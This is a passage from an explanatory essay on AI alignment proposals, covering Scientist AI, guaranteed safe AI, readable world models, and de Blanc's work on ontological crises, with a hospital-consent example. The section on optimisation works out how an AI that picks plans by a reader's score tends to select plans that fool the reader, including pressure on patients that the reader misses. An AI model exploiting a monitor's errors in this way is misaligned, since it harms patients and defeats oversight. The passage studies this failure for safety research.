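R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound, R times C, is one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. They don't measure either number, and a large enough C would make the bound useless.

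Here, "dangerous" means harm that requires coordinated or very large errors. The guarantee doesn't cover a single honest mistake about whether a patient agreed freely, even though that mistake matters most to the patient.

The design also doesn't ensure that the statement "the patient agreed freely" has the same meaning in the predictor as it does for people. A latent variable for "the nurse believed that the patient agreed freely" explains the nurse's note at least as well, which is the same problem as the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the fact to be the better explanation overall because a single fact can explain many sources, such as the note, the messages and a later complaint. They treat this as a premise that needs testing, and say that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They have specified what the rewriting program must do but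 have not yet provided a complete algorithm for it.

### Proofs about a world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues described the guaranteed safe AI programme, which adds a proof. It has three parts: a world model, a specification of what the AI must not bring about, and a verifier that checks the AI's plan against both. A hospital might ask for a proof that a plan leads to surgery without valid consent in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. The British research agency ARIA has funded work in this direction since 2024.

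Engineers already verify small systems this way, including controllers that keep aircraft from colliding, because they can write down the relevant physics, but nobody has equations that predict when a frightened patient will say yes. A proof also holds only for the world model and the specification it uses. If the specification equates consent with a signature, the verifier will approve a plan in which patients sign forms they can't read.

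### A purpose and a competitor

A reader of Ruthenis's 2023 argument objected that an agent's ontology does not fully determine its actions, since two agents with the same world model but different purposes behave differently. Ruthenis agreed and said he had never claimed otherwise. He planned to use the readable model as the foundation for another agent, whose goals people could write in terms of things like a patient's understanding instead of sensor readings. That is a fair reply, but people would still have to choose the goals and check that the new agent plans with the readable model.

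The other common doubt is whether such systems can perform as well as other AI systems. A critic of Ruthenis's agenda says that it amounts to a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs that explain data, and that specialists in that field have long combined neural networks with layered representations. Ruthenis replies that a new approach can make an old problem easy, as the car did for traveling faster than a horse. His analogy doesn't answer the critic's question of whether research on natural abstractions had produced practical algorithms. If the agenda did succeed, others could turn its compressor into a powerful agent, so Ruthenis would share the details only with people he trusts.

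Critics of Scientist AI say that it may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the design changes only the training objective and the way the data are processed. He thinks Scientist AI need not cost more and might be more capable, and that the predictor can become the basis of an agent with similar guarantees. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a subject of current research. LawZero's more immediate plan is to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AIs. This wouldn't require replacing those AIs, but the predictor would have to understand what they are doing.

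| Approach | What builders must supply | State in 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | An exact internal concept and access to the planner | Partial control of a small maze network | There may be no single search to redirect |
| Counterfactual reflection training | Written principles and example situations | Tests of honesty on one model | The model's own version of the concept may be wrong |
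| Readable world model | A learning process whose output people can read, and then a purpose | Theory and research plans | It may come too late or leave out what people value |

Reflection training is the only one of the three that has changed how a commercial language model behaves, so it is the one a hospital could try soon. But it gives people the least control over which concept the model acts on.

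### What optimisation does to an imperfect reader

Once an AI chooses plans by what a reader reports, the reader's mistakes affect the choice. Suppose the reader scores how well each plan respects patients' wishes, and

reading = true value + error

If true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread, then a plan's expected true value is half its reading. A plan with a reading of 4 has an expected true value of 2, because plans with high readings tend to have both high true value and positive error. The plan with the highest reading is still a sensible choice, as long as nobody takes that reading as its true value.

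Large errors can change this. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has some feature that fools the reader and adds 10 to its reading, whatever the plan's true value. With a spread of 1 for both value and ordinary error, the plan with the highest reading has these expected true values:

| Plans compared | Ordinary errors only | One plan in 1,000 fools the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
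| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

An AI that compares 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the reader wrongly rates very highly, and it will then almost certainly choose such a plan. Comparing ten times as many plans has therefore made the result worse. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the highest readings can be almost entirely error. The expected true value of those plans then falls towards that of a random plan.

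A reader can have an excellent average score and still make errors like these. Its errors are also likely to depend on the AI's goal. If pressured patients cancel less often, an AI that tries to reduce cancellations will tend towards plans that involve pressure, and among those it will end up with the ones where the reader misses the pressure. Using consent as a limit makes this problem less severe, because a plan only has to pass and needn't get the highest reading, but it doesn't prevent it.

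Training an AI against a reader can also degrade the reader.

Builders can compare fewer plans and have people or an independent method examine the winning plan before anyone acts on it. An unusually high reading should prompt a closer look. A guardrail needs the same care if another AI can keep submitting plans until one passes.

### Carrying a goal over to a new ontology

Even an accurate connection can break when the AI comes to describe the world differently. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to states in an old ontology that it no longer believes in. He proposes a map φ that translates each new state into a weighted mixture of old ones. The utility of a new state s is then

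U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. If s corresponds to a good old state (utility 1) with weight 0.8 and to a neutral one (utility 0) with weight 0.2, its utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The weights come from comparing how the two models behave. de Blanc also defines a map ψ in the other direction. For a good pair of maps, an agent can predict what an action does in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating back. With T for the table of what an action leads to and A for the table of what the sensors show in each state, this means

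T_new ≈ ψ · T_old · φ and A_new ≈ A_old · φ

and the same with old and new exchanged. A computer adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as it can.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten runs matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

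The ends are easy to translate because the agent can see them. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the second square in the new model would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although the agent never wanted to stand between two squares. de Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the ends, but the middle square maps back to itself with a probability of only 28%.

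de Blanc presents the method as a beginning, and lists several limits. It works only for models with a finite number of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and it is impractical for large ones. An ontology with just 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a map between two of that size has about a trillion entries. The method also requires both models as explicit tables, which nobody has for a neural network.

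A deeper problem is that the map preserves predictions but not the reasons people valued the old states. Suppose a hospital AI used to distinguish only "agreed" (utility 1) from "refused" (utility 0), and has now learned to recognise patients whom an employer coached. If these patients sign and answer questions like willing patients, the map will match them to "agreed" with a weight close to 1. The AI would still value their agreement almost fully, while most people who learned about the coaching would change their minds about its value.

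The average can mislead even when the weights are reasonable. If a state has a utility of 0.8, the agent will prefer it to a 75% chance of a clearly good state, as though the missing 0.2 were a known risk. But the missing 0.2 may reflect a question nobody has decided, such as whether a patient who understood four of the five risks has consented. When a new state's weight is split between old states of very different value, a safer agent would avoid the new state and ask people which old state it should count as.
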